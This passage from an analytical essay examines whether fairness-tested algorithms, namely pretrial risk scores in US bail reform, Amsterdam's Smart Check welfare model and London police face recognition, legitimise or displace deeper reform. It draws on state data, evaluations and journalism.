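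These results do not show legitimation, because someone can reasonably prefer an algorithm that treats groups equally to one that might not and still think that far too many people are in jail. A direct test could randomly assign participants to read about the same jail with no risk score, with a score, or with a score that had passed a fairness test. Researchers would then ask whether a particular defendant's detention was acceptable and whether the county should end money bail. The fairness test would raise acceptance of the detention if legitimation occurs, and it would lower support for ending money bail if displacement occurs.

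### Reforms that lead to further reforms

A partial reform can also make the next one easier. Critics of Chater and Loewenstein cite pensions as an example. Behavioural economists first showed that far more employees save if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. In December 2022 Congress used that evidence to make automatic enrolment a requirement for many employers.

Something similar could happen with bail. If a county uses a score to release more people and most of them return to court, officials will have local evidence that release works. Defence lawyers can use that evidence to argue for releasing whole classes of defendants without a score. The reform might also gain supporters, such as staff who run court reminders and want more funding for them. But the score also has supporters, including the vendors and pretrial officers who help keep it in use.

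In the 1960s, the philosopher André Gorz proposed a distinction that helps separate these cases. A "reformist" reform is limited to what is practical within the existing system and leaves that system intact or stronger. A "non-reformist" reform starts from what people need and shifts power in ways that make further change easier. Prison abolitionists use the distinction to choose among partial measures, since they expect to need many of them.

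The same points table could be part of either kind of reform. One state might require release for everyone below 14 points, close the jail space this frees and spend the savings on transport to court. Another might adopt the table along with a new power to detain anyone who scores 14 or more, and hire staff to run the assessments. The table would do equally well on a fairness test in both states, but the second state would have a larger detention system to defend when someone next proposed to shrink it.

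Gorz assumes that weakening the system is desirable, so his distinction won't persuade someone who thinks the jail is necessary. Applying the distinction also requires predicting what a reform will do. The Sentencing Reform Act strengthened prosecutors, though Congress did not pass it for that purpose, and anyone who classified the law in 1984 by its stated purpose would have got it wrong. Legislators can reduce the risk of such a mistake by reading what a bill does with money and legal powers before they vote.

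## Bail reform with and without risk scores

New Jersey rewrote its bail law around a risk score in 2017. California voters rejected a similar plan in 2020, and Illinois abolished money bail in 2023 but gave scores only a minor role. Comparing these states gives a rough test of whether a score helps or hinders larger reform. Kentucky and Virginia are a useful baseline because their legislators adopted scores but let judges override them, and the number of people locked up hardly changed.

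### New Jersey's package

On one day in October 2012, about 12 percent of the people in New Jersey's jails, 1,547 inmates, were there because they could not post bail of $2,500 or less. Anderson, Redcross and colleagues (2019) explain in *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* that courts also had no legal way to detain defendants they thought dangerous outright, except on a few very serious charges. Judges set high bail instead, and defendants who had the money could pay it and leave.

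In 2013 the state's chief justice set up a committee of government officials, prosecutors, defence lawyers and advocacy groups. Its proposals led to a constitutional amendment and a law that took effect on 1 January 2017. The reform had five main parts:

- Courts almost stopped using money bail.
- Police and judges began to use the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score, and judges also got a recommendation based on it.
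- Prosecutors gained the power to ask a judge to detain a defendant without bail.
- Court staff began to monitor some released defendants through regular check-ins.
- Courts and prosecutors had to meet deadlines, including a first hearing within 48 hours of booking.

The score rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and it flags people with a higher risk of violence. An officer who is unsure whether to choose a summons or a warrant for an arrested person can run the score first. A summons lets the person go home with a court date, while a warrant means jail until the first hearing. At that hearing the judge reads out the score and the recommendation. If the prosecutor does not ask for detention, the judge must release the defendant, with or without monitoring.

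New Jersey courts set money bail as a first condition of release only three times in 2017, but preventive detention became routine. Prosecutors filed 15,925 detention motions against people arrested in 2024, and judges granted 49 percent of them, according to New Jersey Courts.

### Jail, new charges and race after 2017

Anderson and her co-authors work at MDRC, a research organisation. Arnold Ventures, which developed the score, paid for their study. They used data on almost 1.8 million arrests. They fitted a trend to the monthly figures from January 2009 to June 2016, extended it through 2017, and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual figures as the effect of the reform.

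Police made 12.5 percent fewer arrests in July 2017 than the trend predicted. The whole drop was in arrests on minor charges, such as loitering. The table shows how long people arrested that month spent in jail during the first 30 days.

| Time in jail | Predicted | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 3,445 | 3,573 | +4% (not significant) |
| 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16% |
| 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36% |
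| 30 days | 1,106 | 744 | −33% |

About as many people entered jail as before, but they got out sooner. Newark's police were cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches around this time, under an agreement with the federal government. That cutback probably doesn't explain much of the fall in arrests, because the results were similar when the researchers left out Newark's county.

New Jersey's jail population fell by 44 percent between the end of 2015 and 2018, according to WHYY's *N.J. officials finally release data on bail reform. Their conclusion?* The reform may not have caused the whole drop, since that period starts a year before the law took effect, although some counties began trying parts of the new system in mid-2016. The population rose again when courts suspended jury trials during the pandemic, and peaked at 9,340 in 2022, still below its 2012 level. In a review of the years 2022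 to 2024, New Jersey Courts found that in every annual count since 2020, fewer than 100 people were in jail on bail of $2,500 or less.

Just under 14 percent of defendants released between 2017 and 2019 were charged with a new indictable offence, New Jersey's equivalent of a felony, while their case was open. The figure was above 20 percent from 2020 to 2022 and 17.6 percent in 2023. Cases also took much longer, which gave defendants more time to be arrested again. Courts finished 78 percent of cases from 2017 within the follow-up period of up to 22 months, but only 47 percent of those from 2023. Court appearance rates were between 89 and 91 percent before the pandemic and have stayed above 90 percent since, helped by remote hearings. These figures begin in 2017, so they can't show whether defendants behaved better or worse under money bail.

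Black people made up about 54 percent of the jail population in 2012 and still did in 2018 and 2019. Their share rose to 60 percent in 2021 and fell to 55.9 percent by 2024, in a state where 15.2 percent of residents are Black. A large drop in the jail population can greatly benefit Black people even if the disparity, measured as their share of inmates, does not change. If a jail with 1,000 inmates is 54 percent Black and shrinks by 44 percent with the same proportions, it holds 238 fewer Black people and 202 fewer people of other races.

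*Can Bail Reform Improve Racial Equity and Perceptions of Fairness*, a later MDRC study by Anderson, Wasserman and colleagues, found this pattern across the system. Black and white people both received summonses more often and left jail sooner, but racial disparities persisted. The largest were in arrests and first bookings into jail. Police make arrests before any score is calculated, so a fairer score could not have removed the disparity in arrests. The score may contribute to the disparity in bookings, since officers can consult it when they choose between a summons and a warrant. From 2020 to 2023, Black defendants received about 45 percent of all complaints but more than 52 percent of the warrants. Differences in the charges could also explain some of that gap.

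### Stricter advice for the same score

At the start of 2017, the state attorney general's guidelines allowed police to seek a warrant for anyone who scored at least 4 on either scale. In May the attorney general lowered the threshold to 3 and extended the rule to everyone with the violence flag. A person with two scores of 3 could then spend up to two days in jail before seeing a judge, even though someone with the same record and scores had gone home in April.

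In 2022, legislators amended the law to require court staff to recommend that judges not release people charged with certain gun offences. Legislative staff described this as a requirement to deny release, but in its 2026 answers to their questions, the New Jersey Judiciary explained that judges still decide and can detain someone only if the prosecutor asks. Its preliminary figures for the year to June 2025 show that judges detained the defendant in connection with 74 of the 146 serious gun charges that police brought on warrants, or about half. One defendant can face several charges, so the share of people detained may be different, but the recommendation doesn't determine the outcome of every case.

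A 2023 amendment dealt with car theft. Another, in force since January 2026, gives courts more than 48 hours to decide gun cases while laboratories test the weapon. When legislators asked how well the amendments had worked, the Judiciary said it knew of no way to measure this.

The stricter recommendations resemble those ICE wrote into its tool. In the Judiciary's own checks, the score ranked people well throughout. Between 11 and 13 percent of released defendants with the lowest score for new arrests were charged with a new offence, compared with 58 to 66 percent of those with the highest. The violence flag was less informative about any one person. Only 16 to 20 percent of the flagged defendants whom courts released were charged with a new violent offence.

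### What the score contributed

All five parts of the reform started together, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. But the risk score probably didn't cause the fall in minor arrests, because officers usually deal with loitering and similar offences by issuing a summons, which doesn't require a score.

Changes to the first hearing are also a simpler explanation for the faster releases. Before 2017, the hearing came an average of 5.7 days after booking, and the judge did little beyond reading the charges. In 2017 it came after about 29 hours, every defendant had a lawyer, and the judge had to release anyone the prosecutor did not ask to detain. If police in New Jersey had jailed Ruth, the invented defendant accused of shoplifting, she would have gone home under that rule whatever her score. The rule would also have helped the person who stayed in jail in 2012 because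 they could not pay $2,500. The score may have helped police issue more summonses and helped prosecutors choose whom to detain, but neither MDRC study isolates its effect.

The score's political contribution may have been larger. Arnold Ventures quotes Joseph Krakora, then the state's public defender, who called agreement between people of different ideologies the "single-most important reason" for the reform. The committee had proposed the score alongside preventive detention, monitoring and faster trials. Prosecutors and cautious legislators may have been willing to give up money bail because they would have something else to rely on. If so, the score made the larger reform more likely rather than displacing it. However, this account comes from the score's developer, and the power to detain dangerous defendants might have been enough to secure the same agreement.

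New Jersey also built a pretrial service that will be hard to shrink. Its staff produced 54,633 risk scores in 2024. The number of defendants on monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in 2025, mainly because cases took longer and, more recently, because police brought more cases on warrants. Each staff member now monitors about 115 defendants. The Judiciary has asked for another $12.4 million a year to hire more staff. None of that money would pay for the drug treatment, housing or transport that the Judiciary thinks could reduce crime.

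### California's referendum and the reformers' split

In August 2018, California's legislature passed a law to replace money bail. Courts would have sorted most defendants by risk, released most of those at low risk, and been able to detain those at high risk. The bail industry, which stood to lose its whole business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum before the law took effect. The ACLU's California affiliates withdrew their support, and Human Rights Watch campaigned against the law, because it gave judges broad powers to detain people and relied on scores that could reproduce racial bias. In November 2020, about 56 percent of voters rejected the law, and California kept money bail.

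The result does not show how much the score affected the vote. Some people presumably voted no to keep money bail, and others because they wanted to end it in a different way. The law needed about six more percentage points to pass. If more than roughly one in nine no voters would have supported a version without scores, and nobody else had changed sides, then California kept money bail because of the score. If fewer would have, the law would have failed anyway. A version without scores might also have lost voters who wanted some assurance about public safety.

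This danger differs from displacement because the Californian groups never stopped wanting to end money bail. They opposed the risk score because they expected it to shape whatever replaced money bail.

The Intercept reported in 2020 that more than 100 groups, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, had signed a 2018 letter about the dangers of pretrial risk assessment. One of the letter's six recommendations for limiting the harm was an "adversarial hearing" before any detention, where the defendant's lawyer could obtain evidence and call witnesses. Arnold Ventures, then called the Arnold Foundation, said it agreed with many of the letter's principles. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation that had endorsed risk scores, announced that the scores could no longer be part of its work.

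Colin Doyle, a lawyer at Harvard, told The Intercept that a demanding hearing would work better than a prediction because it "makes it taxing to incarcerate someone". This fits Albright's findings about judges' incentives, since the hearing is meant to make jail harder to choose rather than to improve the judge's forecast. Supporters of such hearings also want courts to release most people without one. Sakira Cook of the Leadership Conference said 95 percent could safely go home.

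The reversals count against a simple version of the legitimation argument, because many of the people who knew most about the scores became less willing to accept detention based on them. But judges, legislators and voters might still find a scored system more acceptable, and their opinions matter more to whether it lasts. Kentucky legislators considered a bill that would have required detention for everyone with a high score and made release optional for people with low ones, but it never got out of committee.

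### Illinois since September 2023

Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail when its Pretrial Fairness Act took effect on 18 September 2023. At a first hearing, a judge can detain someone only if the prosecutor asks, the charge is on a list of detainable offences, and there is clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee. The prosecutor must also show that no milder condition would deal with the risk.

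Risk scores are still in use in Illinois. State law allows the supreme court to set up a statewide tool but doesn't require it to (FindLaw, *Statewide risk-assessment tool*). According to an advocates' summary, *Key Accomplishments of the Pretrial Fairness Act* (Coalition to End Money Bond, 2023), a score can't be the only basis for detention, and defence lawyers can challenge its validity in court. Judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, see the same Public Safety Assessment as judges in New Jersey. Illinois is therefore a test of bail reform that makes scores secondary rather than eliminating them.

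Olson, Stemen and colleagues, who are evaluating the law at Loyola University Chicago, report in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that average jail populations fell in the first year by 14 percent in Cook and other urban counties and by 25 percent in rural ones. By July 2025 the statewide total had rebounded considerably but was still below its level before the law, and Cook, Lake and Kane counties were holding more people before trial than they had under money bail.

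Olson, Griffin and Stemen set out the causes of Cook County's rebound in *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population?* The jail population fell by nearly 800 by January 2024, then rose by just over 1,200 by June 2025. The number of detainable cases was stable, but prosecutors asked for detention in 30 percent of them in the first year and 44 percent by June 2025, and the share of these requests that judges granted rose from 60 to 67 percent. Together, these rates mean that about 18 of every 100 detainable cases ended in detention in the first year and about 29 by June 2025, although neither the law nor the score had changed.

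These decisions account for about 41 percent of the rise in jail admissions between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Another 37 percent came from people whose charges did not allow detention at a first hearing. The law makes it much easier to jail someone who has missed court or picked up a new charge while on release, so most of these people had probably done one or the other. Admissions for retail theft doubled, from 709 to 1,437.

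An Illinois prosecutor could not ask a judge to detain Ruth as a danger on a shoplifting charge. But she already had one shoplifting charge pending when police arrested her for another. If both charges were at least Class A misdemeanors, the most serious kind, a judge could hold a hearing and revoke her release in the first case. If she later missed a hearing, a judge could jail her for up to 30 days. The pending case, which added 7 points to her risk score in Kentucky, could therefore lead to jail in Illinois without any score.

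Volunteers from an advocacy network watched 167 detention hearings in Cook County. WTTW News' *Cook County Judges Often Detain Pretrial Defendants Deemed a Low Risk* (2026) reports that 30.5 percent of the defendants had low risk scores, and that judges jailed or electronically monitored 80.4 percent of those, or about 41 of 51 people. Prosecutors had already chosen to seek detention in these cases, so the figures don't show how judges treat low-scoring defendants in general. The chief judge's office objected that the law sets no quota for releases, and said judges were using their discretion to address specific risks.

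About two-thirds of the hearings involved gun possession, and the county's chief prosecutor requires her staff to seek detention for some gun charges. New Jersey's legislators similarly attached a no-release recommendation to such charges. In both states, officials worried about guns relied on the charge, even when the score was low.

Fewer people are in jail, but the total number of people in Illinois either jailed before trial or under pretrial supervision rose by 17 percent, or about 6,500 people, between the start of the reform and July 2025. In rural counties, the number under supervision rose by 138 percent. Olson and his co-authors attribute much of this growth to a new state agency that offers supervision in counties that never had it, and less to the end of money bail.

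Griffin (2024) wrote in *Front & Center #7*, the Loyola centre's newsletter, that a year after the law took effect, court warrants for missed hearings had not increased and crime had fallen. He warned that crime might have fallen further without the law. In April 2026, Olson told county officials that missed court dates still hadn't changed much, according to WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026). He also said that access to lawyers had clearly improved in small rural counties, where only about a third of defendants used to have a lawyer when a judge set bail, and all of them now have one when a judge sets conditions or considers detention. Results differ so much between counties that Olson called the law a statewide policy carried out in 102 different ways, one for each county.

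### Connecticut and Massachusetts

Connecticut made a smaller change in 2017, when its legislators ended cash bail for misdemeanors, except in domestic violence cases and for defendants whom a judge considered a serious risk. The law kept money bail for felonies and did not introduce a risk score. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reports figures from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and reform organisation. The state held just under 4,000 people before trial in an average month of 2016, about 3,600 in 2019 and about 3,500 in June 2026.

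The headline is slightly too bleak, because Connecticut's pretrial population fell by roughly an eighth over the decade. But most of that fall came before 2019, and Vera's researchers blame the continued use of bail for the limited progress. Connecticut's median bail is $50,000, compared with $5,000 in the other states they studied. Its median jail stay is 42 days, compared with 16 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Partial reform can evidently leave most of a state's pretrial population in jail even without a risk score to distract people from the problem.

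Since 2017, Massachusetts judges have had to consider what a defendant can afford when they set bail. This rule targets wealth directly and doesn't require predicting crime. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarises a Harvard Kennedy School report which found that pretrial detention then fell by 40 percent for white people but only 3.1 percent for Black people. In New Jersey, where a risk score was central to the reform, the Black share of the jail population at first stayed the same. Two states can't show that scores protect against unequal outcomes like the one in Massachusetts, but critics who expect racial gaps to narrow once courts stop relying on scores need to explain the Massachusetts result.

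### Bail policy in late 2026

The federal government now opposes ending cash bail. In August 2025 the White House ordered a review of federal funding for states that have eliminated cash bail for crimes that threaten public safety, and in the accompanying press release it blamed bail reform for a crime spree (Griffin, 2025, *Front & Center Newsletter #11*). Loyola's first-year findings gave little support for that claim, and the centre concluded that the Illinois law had changed less than its supporters hoped or its opponents feared.

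Several states have widened preventive detention. In November 2026 Indiana's voters approved a constitutional amendment that lets judges deny bail to people who pose a substantial risk to public safety. Previously judges could deny bail only in murder or treason cases. Tennessee passed a similar measure in 2026 and Texas in 2025, and nearly half of all states already allowed fairly broad preventive detention, according to the R Street Institute's *A Bail Win Overlooked in the Midterms* (2026). R Street, a think tank favouring free markets and limited government, supports these measures, which it sees as a move from detention based on wealth to detention based on risk.

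Green feared that reformers would end up making this argument. New Jersey's courts gained the power to detain people in exchange for nearly giving up money bail. Indiana's amendment adds that power but keeps money bail, so a judge can refuse bail to one defendant and set an unaffordable amount for another.

Risk scores still have mainstream support. The R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) recommends that states require a score at the earliest bail decision, test it regularly and never let it be the sole basis for detention. Illinois also bars detention based solely on a score, and advocates of its rule distrust scores. Supporters and critics of scores now disagree mainly about whether a court should need one at all.

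States and Washington, DC continued to pass criminal justice reforms in 2026. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws, on subjects from juvenile justice to fines, along with some significant reversals.

### Comparing the states

| State and year of law | Money bail | Role of the score | People in jail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2011 | Kept, with advice against it for most defendants | Central but advisory | Little lasting change |
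| New Jersey, in force 2017 | Almost ended | Central but advisory | Down 44% from the end of 2015 to 2018, then a partial rebound |
| Connecticut, 2017 | Ended for most misdemeanors | No new role | Down about an eighth from 2016 to 2026 |
| California, 2018 | Would have ended | Would have been central | Law never took effect |
| Illinois, in force 2023 | Abolished | Optional and secondary | Down 14–25% in the first year, then a rebound, with Cook County above its old level |

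Pretrial detention fell most after states ended or nearly ended money bail, whether the risk score was central to the reform or secondary. Kentucky's score had little effect on its own. New Jersey adopted a score as part of a larger reform, while Illinois abolished money bail without giving a score a leading role. On this evidence, the rules about money and detention matter more than the score.

The difference between the declines in New Jersey's and Illinois's jail populations is not a reliable measure of the risk score's effect. New Jersey also set trial deadlines, and its figures start a year before its law took effect. They count everyone in jail on a single day, while Loyola's figures for Illinois are monthly averages. The pandemic interrupted New Jersey's results but came before the Illinois reform. With five states and at least as many differences between them, several explanations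 fit equally well. One is that prosecutors determine most of the outcome, since judges in New Jersey and Illinois need a prosecutor's request before they can detain someone at the start of a case.

The comparison is even weaker evidence on whether scores entrench injustice. Only California voted on the larger reform, and its ballot combined the score and the end of money bail in a single question. New Jersey's score can't have displaced the near-elimination of money bail, because both took effect on the same day. The score could have made a later reform less likely, such as automatic release for whole classes of offence, but there is no record of legislators dropping a popular proposal because they already had a score.

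Better data from Illinois would help researchers compare counties that use a risk score with counties that don't, before and after 2023. The comparison would be useful because the counties apply the same law so differently. In the first year, prosecutors sought detention in 15 percent of eligible cases in one county and 95 percent in another. The law requires two state bodies to collect and publish the necessary records, but they have not done so, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026). Two organisations have sued to make them comply.

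## Fairness fixes outside the courts: welfare checks in Amsterdam and police face recognition

Amsterdam's welfare office attempted a narrower change than the American bail reforms. It kept its rules and tried to replace only the caseworker's first look at an application with a model designed to be fair. It also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before automating a decision.

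Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is the main article from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw into how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for welfare checks.

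### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and visit the home unannounced. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, and the applicant may have waited longer for money. The city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigations. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

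Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that officer first checked whether the case needed investigating, a second officer investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision.

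The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could inherit any bias in the caseworkers' judgements. The past cases also differed from ordinary applications, because more than half of them had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### The fairness measure Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it calculated the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of the whole group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on this measure and others.

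| Measure | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those who did not need investigating, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those flagged, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, and the last shows the reverse. The city rejected the last measure because officials thought that measure was mainly about the model's efficiency.

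The city's measure is more lenient than it looks. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that doesn't need investigating:

FP / total = FPR × (1 − p)

Here p is the group's base rate, which the table implies was 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. If an engineer had lowered the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7 percent, the model would have passed the city's test. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, it would still have flagged 34 percent of those who were non-Dutch and 26 percent of those who were Dutch. The base rates came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

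### Bias before and after reweighting

In May 2022 the city ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. On the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The caseworkers had different biases and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

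Engineers responded by reweighting the training data, so that errors by applicants with Western nationalities counted for more and errors by others for less. This almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. In internal tests, the new model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city told the public that Smart Check treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

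However, the reweighting widened the gap in the last row of the table, as expected from the impossibility theorems. It also increased the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents. The city had not checked for that, so the journalists found it.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said of the reweighted results, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." His remark is direct evidence that passing a fairness test can help a project go ahead.

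### The clients' council

By then, the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, had already advised the city to end the Smart Check experiment. It gave this advice in March 2022, after first hearing about the model in late 2021. It argued that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the lack of democratic control and to variables such as year of birth, according to the city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam.

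The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project. This addressed only the objection that a designer could fix. Even an unbiased model would have screened every applicant to find a small minority. Council member Anke van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city should have worked on benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, and on the paperwork that recipients must file whenever their circumstances change.

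This argument about priorities is reasonable but not conclusive. Caseworkers were already reading every application for signs of error, and the city wanted to replace that step with one that led to fewer investigations. If Smart Check had worked, some of the people the council represented would have avoided a needless home visit. De Koning thought the council would never have approved of the model because its members feared another scandal.

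Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could work even as a technical fix. A model that is fair to migrants overall and to women overall can still be unfair to migrant women. Engineers could check for that too, but each extra characteristic divides the applicants into smaller groups, and in a small group it is hard to tell bias from chance.

### The live pilot

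The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the opposite of the first model's biases. The journalists also found that it led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at picking out cases with real errors.

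The extra investigations probably happened because the developers had trained the model on cases of which more than half deserved scrutiny, which led it to greatly overestimate how often ordinary applications contain errors. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have solved this. That would not necessarily have corrected the reversal of the bias, which nobody has explained. The pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals, which may be a coincidence or may partly reflect the judgments of the staff who decided which of the model's flags were wrong.

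Chance could also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap of 22 percent. Even if the model were unbiased, a gap at least that large would turn up about 15 percent of the time. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, a gap that large would turn up less than 4 percent of the time. The published accounts don't give these counts, so it is hard to tell how strong the evidence is.

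The city's project page is much more favorable than the journalists' account. It says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. The journalists relied on figures that the city calculated for them, although the city could not fully reproduce some of its own results. Both accounts agree on the deciding point, that the city could not rule out discrimination.

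### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". De Koning and others had wanted about another year to refine the model. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

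Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice to send applicants back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased in its own analysis. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and added that her group had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

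Their defence is a good reason to correct the caseworkers' biases, and to compare any model with caseworkers instead of with perfection. It is a weaker reason to have kept Smart Check, which showed the same kind of biases in the pilot and, by the journalists' figures, was no more reliable than the caseworkers at finding errors.

Amsterdam's experience therefore supports a more limited criticism of design ethics than Green's. He argues that a tool can leave injustice in place even when the engineers succeed, but here they did not succeed outside the test data. The fairness checks also gave Groot Wassink a reason to end the project, so they did not simply make it look acceptable. However, they did not settle whether the city should profile applicants at all. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member from the Green party, complained that she and her colleagues heard about the pilot only in the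 month it was due to start. She thought that deciding what kinds of profiling are justified, among other questions, was a matter for politics and could not be reduced to a checkbox.

### Face recognition since Gender Shades

Smart Check never got beyond its pilot, but police face recognition software improved and the police used it more.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, did much to raise public concern about bias in face analysis. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested newer versions a year later, all three companies had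 cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.

Police want to recognise individuals, which is a different task from guessing gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared 189 recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two different people if those people were Black or Asian than if they were white. The South West Londoner cites this finding against London's police. But the gap varied widely between algorithms and was very small for some of the most accurate ones, so a police force could reduce bias considerably by buying better software.

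### The match threshold

London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Software turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar it is to each face on the list. If the similarity score reaches a preset threshold, officers get an alert and compare the two images before deciding whether to stop the person. If there is no match, the system immediately deletes the person's biometric data.

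In 2021 the force won government funding to test its software. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. In July and August 2022, about 400 volunteers mingled with the crowds at five real police deployments, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly and one in Cardiff. Each volunteer walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory later compared the video with 178,000 stored faces to count false matches, and added the volunteers' photographs to see how often the software recognised them.

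| Threshold | Volunteers correctly recognised | Asian volunteers falsely matched | Black volunteers falsely matched | White volunteers falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

About 45 percent of the walks past the cameras were by white volunteers, 29 percent by Black volunteers and 26 percent by Asian volunteers. The software can be biased or not depending on its match threshold, which the police can change. At a threshold of 0.56, it falsely matched roughly one in five Black volunteers and one in sixty white ones. At 0.64, it made no false matches in any group, but it missed 21 of every 100 people it should have recognised, compared with 6 at the lowest setting.

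Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at settings of 0.60 or above and recommended using them. With slightly more sensitive face detection, the software recognised 89 percent of volunteers at 0.60 and falsely matched seven people, four Asian and three Black. An academic who had led an independent review of the force's earlier trials objected that there were too few cases to support claims that the system was free of bias, according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*.

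The objection is fair, because if everyone had been at equal risk of a false match, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is about 0.55⁷, or 1.5 percent. This doesn't prove bias at 0.60, since picking a comparison after seeing the results can make chance look less likely than it is, but it does show that "not statistically significant" was weak reassurance. The case for 0.64 is stronger, because there were no false matches at that setting, even against a list many times longer than the police use.

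### Ten false alerts in three million faces

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests after alerts. The system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, and police arrested none of the ten (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*). That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. In earlier tests of the same company's software, the rate was about one in 1,000.

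Eight out of ten is still a striking proportion. If a third of the people who passed the cameras were Black, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 0.3 percent of the time. If half were Black, the figure would be about 5 percent. The software may be worse at telling Black faces apart, but the makeup of the watchlist could also be responsible. False matches tend to be between people of the same ethnicity, so if Black people are overrepresented on the list, Black passers-by are more likely to be falsely matched. Mansfield warned that fairness depends on who is on the list as well as on the threshold.

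The force explains ethnic imbalances in its alerts by where it sends the cameras. It focuses on places with a lot of crime, which often have deprived populations too. However, the South West Londoner found that arrests from face recognition were not distributed across London in the same way as offences. If police put cameras in one neighbourhood ten times as often as in another, residents of the first are far more likely to be scanned, and people wanted for the same offence are more likely to be caught there. A laboratory test of error rates can't detect this disparity, which would exist even if the software never made a mistake.

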